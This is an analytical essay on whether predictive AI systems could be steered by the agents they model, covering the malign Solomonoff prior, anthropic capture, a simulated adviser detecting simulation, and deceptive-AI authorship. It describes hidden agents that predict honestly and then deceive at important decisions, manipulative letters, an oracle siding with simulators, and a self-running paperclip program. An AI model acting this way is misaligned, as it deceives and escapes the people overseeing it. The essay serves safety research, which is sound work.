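Some people who work on AI risk go much further and think that a superintelligence would see through any world we could build. They are arguing against a plan to keep an AI behaving well by keeping it permanently unsure whether it is still in training. Imagine that slow and rather dim aliens have a copy of your mind and put you through a series of nested simulations. How would you know when you had reached the real world?

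If aliens were simulating you, you would have several clues. The real world is the first place large enough to explain where you and the aliens came from. It also contains far more computing power than you do, which you could confirm with experiments on systems such as turbulent fluids. You could make brilliant trades on a stock market and check whether the billion ordinary trades that followed were realistic, since the aliens would find it very hard to fake a reaction to moves they don't understand. And the laws of physics are simple, whereas a video game like Minecraft is full of arbitrary choices that point to its designers. The aliens could give you false memories of having run these tests, but they would have to recognize every test you thought of, including those that didn't look like tests.

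Bostrom holds nearly the opposite view, that simulators could easily hide the simulation from the people inside it if they wanted to. The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about whether the simulators or the simulated are smarter. Bostrom imagines an extremely advanced civilization simulating people like us, while the others imagine people like us trying to fool a far more intelligent machine.

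A predictor can be in either position. If it is superhuman and Ana is an ordinary adviser, her situation resembles Bostrom's case, and she probably won't notice that she is simulated. But the officials may also want to know what a rival government's AI system will do. If that system is about as capable as the predictor, emulating it will use most of the computing power, leaving only the remainder to simulate its surroundings. The modeled AI might also ask to use a data center, and the predictor would have to supply the results of whatever it ran there. These demands would give the predictor strong reasons to switch from emulation to a coarse model. The stock-market test also assumes that the mind runs by itself and the aliens control only what it sees. If the predictor forecasts the rival AI's conclusions without running its thoughts, the AI can't carry out an independent test.

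### Suspicion without a flaw

Jozdien agreed with the commenter that it would be strange for simulated agents to find inconsistencies, but had other clues in mind, such as the training process. Training adjusts the network after each error, which pushes the simulated world back when it drifts away from normal behavior, and an agent inside might notice the pushing. This seems far-fetched for Ana, because the network changes only after it makes a prediction, and a later emulation of her wouldn't remember the earlier one. She would have to recognize traces of past corrections in the world around her, and it is hard to say what they would look like. Jozdien didn't feel strongly about any particular clue of this kind.

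The other, more plausible clue is that an agent may find itself in circumstances so improbable that a simulation is the best explanation. Jermyn met this problem when designing a trap for Alice. The predictor is to simulate a world in which humanity has promised to hand over all its military hardware and factories to any superhuman AI that passes a certain test, even though doing so would greatly harm people. Alice is expected to come forward and accept if she is hostile but not if she is well-meaning. But a hostile Alice might reason that humans don't normally surrender without question, conclude that somebody is simulating her, and decline.

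Jermyn's solution is to make the story more ordinary. In a second version, only one country makes the offer, perhaps because it is losing a war. Jermyn also keeps the description short, since every detail gives Alice another chance to notice something wrong, and the predictor can fill in the rest with whatever is most probable. In the final version, Jermyn specifies only that there are opportunities in the world that would benefit an AI and seriously harm people.

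The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose officials ask what she would recommend if the treasury offered her ministry unlimited money. She starts out believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is simulated. She also believes that one in a million real advisers gets such an offer, compared with one in a hundred simulated advisers, because officials often ask about it. The offer is then 10,000 times as likely in a simulation, so the odds that she is simulated rise to about ten to one.

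The emulated Ana has now correctly concluded that she is simulated. But if the treasury really did make the offer, the real Ana would reason the same way, wrongly conclude that she was simulated, and do the same thing. So the emulation has correctly answered the officials' question about what Ana would do. They may have hoped to learn how she would respond if she took the offer at face value, but the real Ana wouldn't take it that way.

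Prominent people may have a similar reason to suspect that they are simulated, even without a hypothetical question. The FAQ imagines someone like Elon Musk wondering why he is in such an extraordinary position. If simulators run many partial simulations and prefer to put interesting people in them, a large share of famous lives would be simulated. Bostrom calls this reasoning murky. If it works, it applies to an adviser whose memo will decide what a government does, since officials have more reason to ask a predictor about her than about someone less influential. But this reason, too, applies equally to the real Ana and the emulated one.

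### Emulations of people who already believe it

Some real people already think they may be living in a simulation. Bostrom, for example, gives the idea a "substantial probability" in the FAQ, but he also says that people in a simulation should, to a first approximation, do what they would do anyway, such as brushing their teeth and getting enough sleep. A faithful emulation of Bostrom would therefore correctly suspect that it was a simulation and still behave much as he does. Jozdien observes that people in general often discuss the simulation hypothesis but hardly change what they do because of it.

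A few people may take the possibility that they are simulated more seriously. If the real Ana would recommend plan B because she thinks a predictor is computing her, an emulation that recommends it for the same reason predicts her correctly, as did the coarse model with that belief.

This is different from the case where an emulation behaves unlike the original because it is in a different situation. The FAQ makes a similar distinction when discussing an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene. Greene warned that if we found experimental evidence that we live in a simulation, our history would diverge from those of unsimulated civilizations, and the simulators might then lose interest and shut us down. Bostrom points out that philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because simulated and real civilizations can consider the same arguments and reach the same conclusions.

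We can apply this to Ana with the earlier payoffs, in which a forecast of plan B alarms the officials into saving more money than plan A would. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to being simulated, so she recommends plan A 77% of the time. She then reads an article about the simulation argument that raises her probability to 0.5, and the chance that she recommends A falls to 12%. An emulation that reads the same article changes in the same way, so its forecast of 12% is correct. Now suppose there is no article, but the emulation sees the meeting room move from the third floor to the fourth and becomes equally suspicious. Its chance of recommending A also falls to 12%, but the real Ana, whose meeting room did not move, still recommends A 77% of the time.

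The two emulations have the same belief and make the same recommendation. We can tell them apart only by asking whether the real Ana would also have encountered what convinced each one. She would have encountered the article but not the moving room.

This complicates two safety measures. Jozdien suggests wording the question so that the simulated agent is highly skeptical of reasoning about simulations. A designer could also use Bostrom's trick of rerunning the emulation whenever it starts to suspect that it is simulated. Both would remove the suspicion that comes from a moving room, but also the suspicion that the real Ana shares. If there is a one-in-five chance that she will read the article, the correct forecast for plan A is 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.77, or 64%, but a predictor that discards every suspicious Ana will report 77%.

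## How a modeled agent could influence the predictor's output

An emulated Ana who has concluded that a predictor is computing her may still be unable to influence its forecast deliberately. To do that, she also needs a goal that concerns the world outside the simulation, an output channel that conveys her behavior to the officials, and enough weight in the predictor's average to shift the forecast noticeably.

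Many goals concern only the agent's own surroundings, so they give a simulated agent no reason to influence the forecast. If a simulated Ana wants a promotion, she can get only a simulated one, and a forecast of plan B won't help her get it. If she cares only about the budget of the ministry around her, plan A saves money whether that ministry is real or simulated, so her belief about where she is doesn't affect her recommendation. In the earlier example, she recommended B because she cared about the real government's money, which she could affect only through a forecast. A conscientious official might well care about that, but the example needs it as an extra assumption.

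How much a modeled agent can communicate through the output depends on what the predictor reports. If officials see only a probability for plan A, Ana can only push that number up or down. She can do more if they read her words. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) mentions the idea of running a company by having a language model simulate interviews with a successful chief executive like Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize what people are using his answers for, and could then use any answer to send them a message. Ana must also know which parts of her behavior the predictor uses. If it uses only the last line of her memo, a warning she shouts in the corridor won't reach the officials.

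### Weight in the average

A predictor like the Scientist AI averages over many theories, so a single misbehaving agent model affects the forecast only in proportion to its weight. Suppose an honest theory gives plan A a probability of 0.88. A rival theory contains an emulation of Ana who wants to alarm the officials, and gives plan A 0.12. If the rival has a share *w* of the weight and the honest theory has the rest, then

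forecast for A = 0.88 − 0.76*w*

To bring the forecast down to 50%, the rival needs half of all the weight.

A theory that keeps making bad forecasts won't get that much. Suppose the rival gives plan A 0.12 on every question, while the real Ana recommends A 88% of the time. Each time she does, the rival's odds against the honest theory fall by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. Each time she recommends B, they rise by the same factor. Measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, the average loss per question is

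0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.12) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12/0.88) ≈ 2.2 bits

After ten questions, the rival has typically lost about 22 bits, which reduces its odds by a factor of about four million.

A more patient rival would predict the real Ana correctly until an important question came up, and only then give a false prediction. Until that point its forecasts would match the honest theory's, so it would lose nothing by waiting. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post about attacks on idealized predictors, expects attackers to do this, so a long period of passive observation wouldn't expose them.

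If the two theories have the same record, their relative weight depends only on their priors, and so on their lengths. Each extra bit halves the prior, which gives these results for the one forecast where the rival departs:

| Length of the rival theory | Its share of the weight | Forecast for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the honest theory | 0.1% | 87.9% |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 79.6% |
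| Same length | 50% | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 20.4% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 12.1% |

If the real Ana then recommends A, the rival's odds fall by a factor of 7.3, but by then the officials have read the forecast.

The patient strategy also requires the emulated Ana to recognize whether officials are about to act on the answer or somebody is testing the predictor on an old case. If she starts afresh with every query, she has to tell this from the present question alone, because she can't remember how many questions came before.

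### Ten extra bits

The first of Bengio and colleagues' two penalties on hidden agendas is a lower prior. A theory in the Scientist AI is a set of causal variables, each depending directly on only a few others. Bengio and colleagues think that adding an agent with its own goals to such a theory would take additional instructions. Ten extra bits would cut the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate agency would probably take many more bits.

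As the table shows, this is strong protection against a single rival. A rival with a ten-bit handicap moves the forecast by less than 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the officials drop plan A whenever its forecast is below 80%, the rival can change their decision only when the honest forecast is within that distance of 80%.

The protection is weaker against many rival theories. If 1,024 theories each have a ten-bit handicap, their combined weight equals that of the honest theory, and if they all shift the forecast toward plan B, it drops to 50%. If they shift it in different directions, their effects will partly cancel out.

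Questions about improbable situations can also shift the predictor toward the rival theory. Suppose officials ask what Ana would recommend if the treasury offered her ministry unlimited money. The honest theory assigns this offer a probability of one in a million, and the rival assigns it one in ten. When the predictor assumes the offer has been made, the rival's odds improve by a factor of 100,000, from 1,024 to one against to about 98 to one in favor. If the theories still disagree about plan A as before, the forecast drops to about 13%.

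Bengio and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which a question contradicts what the predictor knows. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective and a hidden agent could choose which one to give. They propose rejecting questions whose premises are too improbable. This would block the question about unlimited money, but it would also prevent officials from using the predictor to prepare for very unusual events.

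The assumption that an agenda needs extra instructions is also doubtful for emulations. In the example of the emulated Ana who became suspicious when the meeting room moved to another floor, the theory describes her brain, her wish to save public money and a badly simulated ministry, but it contains no instruction to alarm the officials. She comes up with that plan herself, so it adds nothing to the theory's length.

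### Universes in short programs

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took this possibility much further, arguing that an ideal predictor could come under the influence of entire civilizations that nobody had put into it. Mark Xu explains the argument in more detail and tries to quantify it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The predictor in question uses Solomonoff induction, the idealized search through all computable theories. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines its prior as

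ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(i)) × σᵢ(x)

Here *x* is a string of data, and σᵢ(x) is the probability that theory *i* assigns to *x*. K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number *i*. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions become accurate after enough observations. The formula doesn't penalize running time, so a short program that takes a trillion years to run gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

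Xu considers programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out the person's typing. The third could be the shortest of the three, since the universe may have started in a simple state, while a room full of furniture takes many bits to describe. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simpler laws, the fourth program might be shorter still.

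Xu uses an example from programming to show how such a detour could be the shortest route. In an imaginary language, you have to type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program would be to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add one command, with its letters repeated, to run it. The resulting program would then have any security flaws in the ordinary code.

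The argument goes like this:

1. A short program generates a universe with simple laws, such as the Game of Life.
2. Life eventually evolves there, and agents with goals spread through much of the universe.
3. These inhabitants discover that their laws are simple. They conclude that their universe has considerable weight in the Solomonoff prior, so what they do affects the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
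4. They work out where a short program would read its output from their universe, for example from one cell at regular intervals, and take control of the likeliest places.
5. They look for civilizations that use the prior to make important decisions, and write correct predictions of those civilizations' data into the output.
6. When a decision comes up that they care about, they write a prediction that serves their own goals.

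Xu estimates that such a program would be about 16 bytes long and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted the Game of Life into six bytes, which contain about four bytes of information. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square takes another eight bytes, and a rule for reading the output perhaps two. Xu guesses that the data leading up to an important decision in our world contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that predicts them must be about that long, and the code for the universe and its inhabitants is a tiny part of it.

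An honest program also needs those million bytes, so the inhabitants must have some other advantage over it. According to Christiano and Xu, the inhabitants can ignore most predictors. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior in which the inhabitants' own universe is especially simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Inhabitants who concentrate on important decisions in those universes increase their weight there by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², which is worth 30 to 40 bits. An honest program that describes our physics and then locates a camera doesn't use the fact that somebody will base an important decision on the camera's data, so it needs more bits than the inhabitants do to locate the camera.

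A rival with a 30-bit advantage would determine the forecast almost completely, by the arithmetic in the table. Christiano thinks the inhabitants are probably the largest part of the prior whenever someone uses it for an important decision.

The ten-bit penalty doesn't help here. Xu discusses the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then turns malicious must be longer than one that never turns malicious. That would be true if a programmer had to write in the change, but here the inhabitants decide on it themselves. The program contains only the laws of their universe, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output.

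This is the strongest case for thinking that detail matters. The inhabitants have to discover physics, study other civilizations and wait for the right moment, and a coarse agent model can do none of that. They infer from the simplicity of their laws that someone may be computing them, so they don't need a clue like the moving room. However, this detail is in a universe that nobody asked about, and a rule against emulating people like Ana would not exclude it.

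### Could the inhabitants succeed?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the Solomonoff prior isn't computable, so no scientist or AI system can use it. The prior also depends on which universal machine runs the programs, although the versions come to agree as data accumulate. A real predictor would have to use one of the prior's computable approximations.

The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can study civilizations that use a practical approximation. But people who need timely forecasts will choose an approximation that favors fast programs, and a program that has to run a universe for billions of years is extremely slow. The inhabitants may therefore have a lot of weight in the prior but hardly any in the approximations they can study.

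The modeled agents also can't find out which of their actions the predictor reads until after they have taken that action. The predictor is running their universe, so to see what it will do they would have to simulate themselves, and a self-simulation can't run ahead of the original.

Defenders of the argument reply that the inhabitants only have to make good guesses. One of ten experts advising a government can work out what impresses the officials without having a copy of the government to experiment on. Chess programs find good moves with a very crude model of what the opponent is thinking.

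The disagreement is about whether a small error in the approximation has only small consequences. Sometimes the consequences are large. If engineers ignore air friction, their equations describe most of the flow around a wing quite well but leave out a thin layer of air next to the surface, which makes the calculated forces on the wing badly wrong. If ignoring uncomputability is a mistake of this kind, the argument fails. The defender who came up with the ten experts accepted this but thought, without much confidence, that it probably wasn't that kind of mistake.

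Another critic objected that the inhabitants can't know what their universe's output is. The critic pictured a machine that computes the universe on one set of tapes and writes its output on a separate tape. The output tape has no effect on the others, so the inhabitants can't tell from anything they observe when the machine writes a 0 or a 1. If there are 80 unknown writing instructions with three options each, they can be combined in 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, ways.

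Christiano answered that the honest program has the same problem, because only a tiny fraction of writing rules would copy data from one particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants could also write the same message in many places, for example in the arrangement of star-sized lumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe. He thinks a short rule is much more likely to read one of those than a hard drive on a moving planet. That seems plausible, but the argument depends on which program is shorter, and nobody has written any of them.

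Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth partly gave up the view that Solomonoff induction reasons correctly. On that view, if Solomonoff induction took the possibility of hostile simulators seriously, people should too, and nobody would be under attack. Wyeth's mind changed after conversations at a conference with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others, who pointed out that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer. It leaves open the possibility that its data come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. A theory without simulators therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. Simulators would only be interested in decision makers, so a theory that includes simulators provides much of this information without using extra bits for it.

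Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who compared our planet with a copy of it that simulators build in another universe with the same laws:

length for the original = laws + our starting conditions + location of the planet

length for a copy = laws + their starting conditions + location of the copy

Dai argued that these lengths are about equal. If the simulators make a trillion copies, the copies together have about a trillion times the weight of the original, provided each copy is as easy to locate as the original. But singling out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of a trillion and would cancel the advantage. However, the original is also one planet among a vast number, so locating it takes many bits too.

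Despite the change of mind, Wyeth lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about universes they will never visit. Their theory also loses weight each time an important moment passes and nothing strange happens. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

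### Predictors that doubt their own data

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes an argument that doesn't depend on short programs. In its example, humanity has a superintelligent oracle and is in a border dispute with aliens. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years from now if they go to war, and how likely if they give up the territory. By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the president would approve.

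But the oracle reasons that a simulation containing only an oracle and its data takes little compute to run. Important decisions are rare in the real world, and simulators could copy each of them millions of times, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It decides that the simulation's most likely purpose is to influence oracles that reason this way, by showing them good results when they give the advice the simulators prefer. The oracle estimates that most civilizations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving up the territory.

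Which choice looks better can depend on whether the oracle is asked for probabilities or expected values. In an invented example, suppose the oracle is 90% sure that it is in a simulation where the president will approve of surrender and disapprove of war. In the real world, the probability of approval is 0.9 after a war and 0.2 after a surrender. The oracle then forecasts a 9% chance of approval after a war (0.1 × 0.9) and a 92% chance after a surrender (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). But people have far more at stake in the real world, where whole planets depend on the decision. If they value a good result there at 1,000 and a good result in a simulation at 1, war has an expected value of 90 and surrender about 21. Matolcsi concludes that the main mistake was to ask for probabilities when the decision depended on expected values.

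Those values are hard to specify in advance. *Some problems with making induction benign* discusses a similar remedy, which gives more weight to predictors whose decisions affect a large part of the universe. The designers would have to know which parts of the universe are important before they could use the predictor to learn about it, and simulators could exploit any mistake, for instance by giving their copies control over a region that only looks important.

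Matolcsi's version also weakens the connection between an agent model's detail and its influence. The oracle uses only a coarse agent model, an estimate of what simulators in general would want, and does all the reasoning about simulations itself, without emulating any simulator. The simulators don't have to exist, as long as the oracle predicts that they probably do.

Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of problem anthropic capture. In their account, a predictor always has some representation of its "cameras", the process that turns events in the world into its data. It might represent them as specific physical things, such as a program that collects pages from the internet during certain years. If that representation is correct, the predictor will never predict what a simulated internet would show, because a simulation would involve different cameras. Alternatively, it might treat its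 cameras as unknown and consider every process that could have produced the data, as Solomonoff induction does. Some of those processes are simulations, and the people who run them can change what happens next.

A predictor of the second kind could start out assigning a high probability to being in a simulation. An unlikely question could also raise that probability, as it did for the emulated Ana when the treasury offered her unlimited money. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its data being simulated. Officials ask about an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance in the real world and a one-in-a-thousand chance in a simulation. After assuming the event has happened, the predictor assigns equal probabilities to its data being real and being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this limits how unusual a question anyone can safely ask. Adding details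 to the question doesn't help, because a simulation could contain those details too.

One hope is that a predictor might never represent the possibility of being simulated, since it can do well in training without doing so. But if training produces a very general method of searching for explanations, the search will include simulations as a side effect. Being confident that a predictor doesn't represent this possibility would probably require some way to look inside it and see how it represents its cameras.

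### What limited computing power changes

No real predictor has enough computing power to run a universe until life evolves in it, so it can't use a theory that requires this, however short the theory is. Bengio and colleagues' second penalty, that planning takes computing power away from prediction, therefore counts more against Christiano's inhabitants than the ten extra bits do.

An explicit penalty on running time could have a similar effect on an idealized predictor. Xu discusses the speed prior, which penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of that time adds one bit to the penalty. The penalty for a program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps is 332 bits, about ten times what the inhabitants gain by concentrating on important decisions. A fast honest program would therefore beat theirs even if it were a few hundred bits longer. It would still lose if it were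 thousands of bits longer, which is possible when the data take up a million bytes.

The same penalty would exclude most emulations of Ana. By Bostrom's figures, emulating her brain for a week would incur a penalty of 66 to 76 bits. With the earlier probabilities of 0.98 for the emulation and 0.88 for the coarse model, the emulation gains about 0.16 bits per recommendation. The predictor would need a record of more than 400 recommendations for that gain to offset the penalty.

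However, a theory can include simulators without simulating them. It could combine the claim that the data come from a planet under alien control with general reasoning about what the aliens would do, which takes few bits and little time. *Some problems with making induction benign* gives this as a reason to doubt that the speed prior would work. A commenter replied that the theory would still have to simulate the aliens to predict what they would write. That is true for a long message, but Matolcsi's oracle only had to predict which of two options the simulators would prefer. A reviewer of Xu's post also thinks that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that favors simple explanations of its own observations, and that it is dangerous to rely on the AI not being clever enough to think of simulators.

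If a predictor has enough computing power to emulate Ana, the computing penalty does little to discourage emulations in which she plans how to alarm the officials. Emulating a brain for an hour takes about the same number of operations whether the brain is making that plan or comparing cost estimates. The planning makes the forecast worse only if it changes what she recommends or leaves her too little time to do her work properly. If she plans for an hour and then writes the same memo as the real Ana, the record provides no evidence against that emulation until she recommends something else.

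## The argument that ascribed optimization is dangerous without self-awareness

Suppose Ana has never heard of predictors, and the model of her contains nothing about them. It represents her only as wanting the cabinet to adopt plan A and being good at her job. She is about to write to the cabinet, and officials ask the predictor to show them her letter in advance.

The predictor has to work out what letter a skilled adviser would write to persuade the cabinet, and it shows that letter to the officials. The officials have much the same doubts about plan A as the ministers do. The letter answers those doubts very well, so the officials start preparing for plan A.

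The general argument has three premises:

1. To predict what a capable agent will do about a goal, a predictor works out what would serve that goal.
2. The result appears in the predictor's output.
3. People read the output and act on it.

So a predictor can promote a goal that neither it nor its users have. The modeled Ana doesn't need to represent the predictor, suspect that she is simulated, or care about anyone outside the simulation. Even a predictor that kept all borrowed knowledge out of her model would produce the same letter. The officials would be just as persuaded if the predictor retrieved a good answer from its training text instead of running a search. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models do this in well-known games.

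The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the argument with a story. A developer has built a text predictor that wants nothing, remembers nothing between queries and has no conception of itself as a particular machine. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, it returns a short program. The program queries the predictor for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The program uses a made-up command to call the predictor, because the predictor doesn't know how anyone is running it.

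The predictor produced the program because it was modeling a helpful assistant, which would know about this tool and use it. No hidden motive is needed to explain it. In one ending, the developer reads the code and decides not to run it, and nothing happens. In the other, the program runs, improves itself and eventually kills everyone, though the essay concedes that errors could easily have crashed it first. The endings differ only in whether somebody acts on the output, so the third premise matters as much as the other two.

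### Does a model of an agent become an agent?

*Weeping Agents* (pleiotroth, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that anything that holds the image of an agent becomes an agent. The title alludes to the Weeping Angels, aliens in the television series *Doctor Who* that look like statues. In the series, anything that holds the image of an angel becomes an angel.

The argument starts by defining an agent in the ordinary way, as something with a model of some part of the world, a utility function that scores possible outcomes, and a way of acting. It then shortens this to the claim that agents are mechanisms by which the future influences the past. For example, Ana recommends plan A today because of the money she expects it to save next year. A commenter suggested saying "possible futures", since the savings may never come, and pleiotroth agreed.

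A purely factual model of the ministry has to include Ana's recommendation, which she chose by thinking about the future. The model's forecast therefore also depends on possible futures, and it changes the present when officials use it. By the shorter definition, the predictor has become an agent, though not necessarily one with Ana's goal. pleiotroth says this happens "by logical necessity" and concludes that anyone who wants a non-agentic system has to keep all agents out of its data.

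This argument proves too much. A printed collection of a grandmaster's games contains moves that the grandmaster chose by thinking ahead, and it changes how its readers play. The book is therefore an agent by the shorter definition, but not by the ordinary one, because it has no utility function and doesn't compare outcomes. The two definitions aren't equivalent, and the conclusion follows only from the shorter one.

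Still, a predictor can respond to new events, unlike a book or a file of Ana's old letters. If plan A's contractor goes bankrupt, the predictor can produce a new letter that deals with the bankruptcy. It can do this for goals and situations that aren't in its data. Its output keeps serving the goal as circumstances change, which is a large part of what makes agents dangerous.

But the goal it serves depends on the question. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. Suppose officials ask a neutral predictor for Ana's letter in favor of plan A, and then for the letter her colleague Ben will write against it. The predictor will do equally well at both, so it has no preference between the plans, even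 though each letter argues for only one side.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't consider a language model goal-directed if it has only learned to model human text, but they note that it often behaves like an agent, by imitation, when the context sets a goal. So *Weeping Agents* seems wrong that the predictor must become an agent, at least in any sense that wouldn't also apply to a library, though it is right that a guarantee about the predictor's goals doesn't cover the letters the predictor produces.

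### The best of a million letters

To estimate how persuasive a predicted letter could be, suppose the persuasiveness of Ana's first drafts follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above her average draft. The real Ana writes three drafts and sends the best one. But the predictor models her as literally wanting the most persuasive letter, so it generates N drafts that she could have written and predicts that she will send the best of them.

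The best of N drafts is below some level *y* only if all N of them are. If Φ(y) is the share of drafts below *y*, then

P(best ≤ y) = Φ(y)^N

*Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) uses this formula to calculate that the best of 1,000 drafts averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and is between 2.68 and 4.05 above it in 95% of cases. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives an average of 4.86 for the best of a million. The online guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for small numbers of drafts.

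| Drafts compared | Average persuasiveness of the best | Share of Ana's first drafts at least that persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the real Ana) | 0.85 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 in 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1 in 1.7 million |

If Ana wrote one draft a week, she would need about 33,000 years on average to write one as persuasive as the typical best of a million. She could have written any of the drafts, so nothing in the winning letter needs to look unlike her own writing. The predictor has only overstated how thoroughly she chooses among drafts, but that is enough to make the letter more optimized than anything she will ever send.

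If officials asked directly for the most persuasive letter possible, they would know it was designed to persuade. Here they asked what Ana would write, so they will read the answer as information about her and may not be on their guard.

The example assumes that the predictor measures persuasiveness perfectly. If its estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual persuasiveness, the draft it picks from a million is about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Returns also diminish: even with perfect measurement, going from a thousand drafts to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations. And actual persuasiveness may have an upper limit, unlike a bell curve, because some ministers won't change their minds whatever anyone writes.

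A persuasive letter also needn't be accurate. By the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, persuasiveness and accuracy would need a correlation of about 0.78 to give an even chance that the most persuasive of 10 drafts is also the most accurate. With 193 drafts, the correlation would need to be about 0.92. With any positive correlation, the most persuasive draft is still likely to be more accurate than average. But if letters persuade better when they leave out caveats, the correlation might be −0.2. The most persuasive of a million drafts would then be about one standard deviation less accurate than Ana's average draft.

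### Matching Ana's real rationality

An obvious reply is that this is just a bad forecast. The real Ana compares three drafts, so a good predictor should model her as doing so.

The exp(βQ) formula shows what this involves. Let Q be the persuasiveness *q* of a draft. On a bell curve, drafts of persuasiveness *q* occur in proportion to exp(−q²/2), and the formula multiplies this by exp(βq):

exp(−q²/2) × exp(βq) ∝ exp(−(q − β)²/2)

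If the pool of drafts is large enough, the persuasiveness of the predicted letters follows the same bell curve as that of Ana's drafts, moved up by β standard deviations. Setting β = 0.85 therefore gives letters that are on average as persuasive as hers. With β = 4, only about one in 32,000 of her first drafts would be at least as persuasive as the average predicted letter. A predictor that learned from enough of her letters should settle near β = 0.85.

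Language models have tended to overestimate how well people optimize. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict human choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with always taking the option with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest model and generally higher for more capable ones. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

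Those models date from 2024, but later results are similar. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains when they have no explicit instructions about the task. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models replaced people in experiments on business operations, and their orders and forecasts were on average closer to the optimum than the human participants'.

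Results were less uniform in the fifteen studies of strategic games that Teo collected. In games where players try to guess a fixed fraction of everyone's average guess, models came closer to the theoretical solution than people did. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, although a purely selfish player would never cooperate. These models seem to have predicted an idealized person, who is sometimes cleverer and sometimes nicer than real people.

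Training on human choices helps models predict them. Liu and colleagues mention that simple models other researchers trained on the gambling data captured people's decisions well, and that a language model did similarly well after such training. Teo thinks such training has not closed the gap in strategic games, but cites a model whose answers came 36% closer to people's after it learned from past social-science experiments. So calibration works best with thousands of records of similar choices. The predictor is unlikely to have thousands of Ana's letters along with the drafts she rejected.

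Even perfect calibration leaves two problems, the first being that users can do the selecting themselves. If officials request 1,000 sample letters from the predictor and keep the most persuasive one, they get the best of 3,000 drafts, which is about 3.5 standard deviations above Ana's average.

The other problem is that some agents really are that capable. If an AI system takes over Ana's job and compares a million drafts before it sends one, the accurate forecast is the letter at 4.86, and predicting a safer letter would be less accurate.

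### Text that a hostile AI might have written

A predictor may also attribute a text to a highly capable agent that the prompt never mentioned. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gave an example from chess in 2023. An exceptionally strong game would most likely have been played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by machines in 2022. So the better the text that users ask for, the more likely the predictor is to attribute it to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this when GPT-3.5 continued an essay on the future of AI and ended by crediting "an AI writer", though its training after pretraining may have made this more likely.

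Suppose officials ask the predictor to show them a letter from Ana's office that changes the mind of every minister in the cabinet. The chance that a person will write such a letter is one in a million. The chance that a manipulative AI has secretly taken over the office's drafting is one in ten thousand, and such an AI would succeed half the time. The AI is then 50 times as likely as a person to be the author, so the predictor will show the officials an AI's manipulative letter about 98% of the time.

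*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of asking a predictor for a full solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. People are unlikely to find one so soon, so the most likely source might be a deceptive AI, whose "solution" would be an attempt to manipulate whoever reads it. The predictor's data need not contain any text by such an AI, as long as the predictor understands that one could exist and might do dangerous things. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do.

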